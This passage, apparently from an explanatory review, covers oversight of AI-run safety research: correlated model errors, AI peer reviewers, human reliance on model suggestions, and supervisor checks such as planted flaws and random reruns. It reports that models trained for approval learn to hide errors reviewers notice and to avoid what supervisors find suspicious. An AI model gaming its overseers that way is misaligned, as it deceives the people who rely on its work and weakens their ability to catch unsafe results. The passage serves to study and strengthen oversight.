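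Combining evidence is also such a task. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a reassuring paper is twice as likely to appear if the model is safe. Ten independent reassuring papers would reduce the chance that it is unsafe to about 0.1%. But suppose the papers share a theoretical framework that has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case they would look just as reassuring for an unsafe model. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%, and no number of further papers from the same framework can lower it much.

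Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find because training for approval removes the ones that reviewers notice. They also expect agents to make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, to make the same errors as one another because they share weights and training data, and to produce more work than people can review carefully. Eventually agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow. In most fields later experiments expose mistakes, but an unsafe model could do great harm before anyone discovered that its safety assessment was wrong.

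The claim about training for approval has the best support, since Yang and colleagues observed it directly. There is also some evidence for shared errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI. The correlation between Claude Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. The errors of copies of a single model would probably be even more correlated.

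Unfamiliar mistakes may be less of a problem than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. People working without AI help correctly answered 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so people can easily see some errors that a model has trouble avoiding. But answering a question is easier than finding the fault in a persuasive paper.

The effect of paper volume is mostly theoretical so far. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which authors either explore or write whatever reviewers like, and reviewers either check carefully or skim. Low-effort papers add to reviewers' workload and make skimming more attractive, and skimming then rewards more low-effort papers. In the model, a field can get stuck in this state or remain in a healthy one under the same rules. The model's inputs are illustrative, so it can't show which way any actual field is heading.

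It is also unclear how much worse automated research would be than human research. An AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in published AI research, which human reviewers had presumably missed or tolerated. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the difference but propose ways to do so, such as giving non-experts work that experts can check. Their argument is strongest for safety assessments of new models and much weaker for research in which a failed result soon exposes a mistake, as when one of the nine agents' top ideas made no clear difference in Anthropic's production training.

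### How people can keep up

Models with better judgment can help people find flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were ones where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a reader might have to work through a long list of objections to find the real errors.

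Help from a model can also weaken a person's judgment. In one part of Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons. People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A different form of help, from Gemini, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, with a similar drop on questions that Gemini got wrong. These comparisons weren't a strict experiment, but they suggest that people should record their own verdict before they see the model's.

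Labels can improve too. Discussion and confidence filtering made the researchers' preferences in TASTE more consistent. Structured ratings may also help. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts used a standard checklist to assess 280 AI-assisted social science projects without knowing how each was produced. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checklist covered feasibility, the credibility of causal claims and consistency, which are easier to agree on than whether a project is worth doing.

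However, agreement doesn't always mean better judgment. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see the paper clearly, or it may have pulled them towards one opinion. The cross-checks between separate pairs of researchers give TASTE some protection against the latter.

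Experimental results can correct mistaken approval more directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of appearing correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Visible failures also restore people's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident in the code.

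### What a supervisor can still check

A model that predicts its supervisor's verdicts almost perfectly is a useful first filter but adds almost nothing as a second opinion. If two reviewers each accept 20% of flawed outputs and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. Requiring both approvals would then cut the flawed share of accepted work from about 8% to 2%. If the second reviewer is a model that copies the first, it accepts the same flawed outputs, and the share stays at about 8%.

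The supervisor can still look at evidence that played no part in the earlier verdicts. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which an auditor looking for hidden faults in AI-run research was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time when it had the records of how the work was done. The supervisor can also write down what a paper ought to contain before reading it, which may expose the kind of omission that every system in Litvak's test missed.

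Planting flaws in a model's outputs lets supervisors measure how often they accept flawed work. If a supervisor used to accept 10 of 50 flawed outputs and now accepts 22, the increase is unlikely to be chance. But people can only plant flaws they have thought of, and training has already removed many of the model's more noticeable flaws. The test therefore probably underestimates how many of the remaining flaws get through.

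Rerunning experiments doesn't have this weakness, as long as the rerun could expose the flaw. If 17% of accepted results are flawed, rerunning 20 of them should turn up about three flawed ones. The supervisor should choose the 20 at random, because a model trained on the supervisor's approval will have learned to avoid whatever the supervisor finds suspicious.
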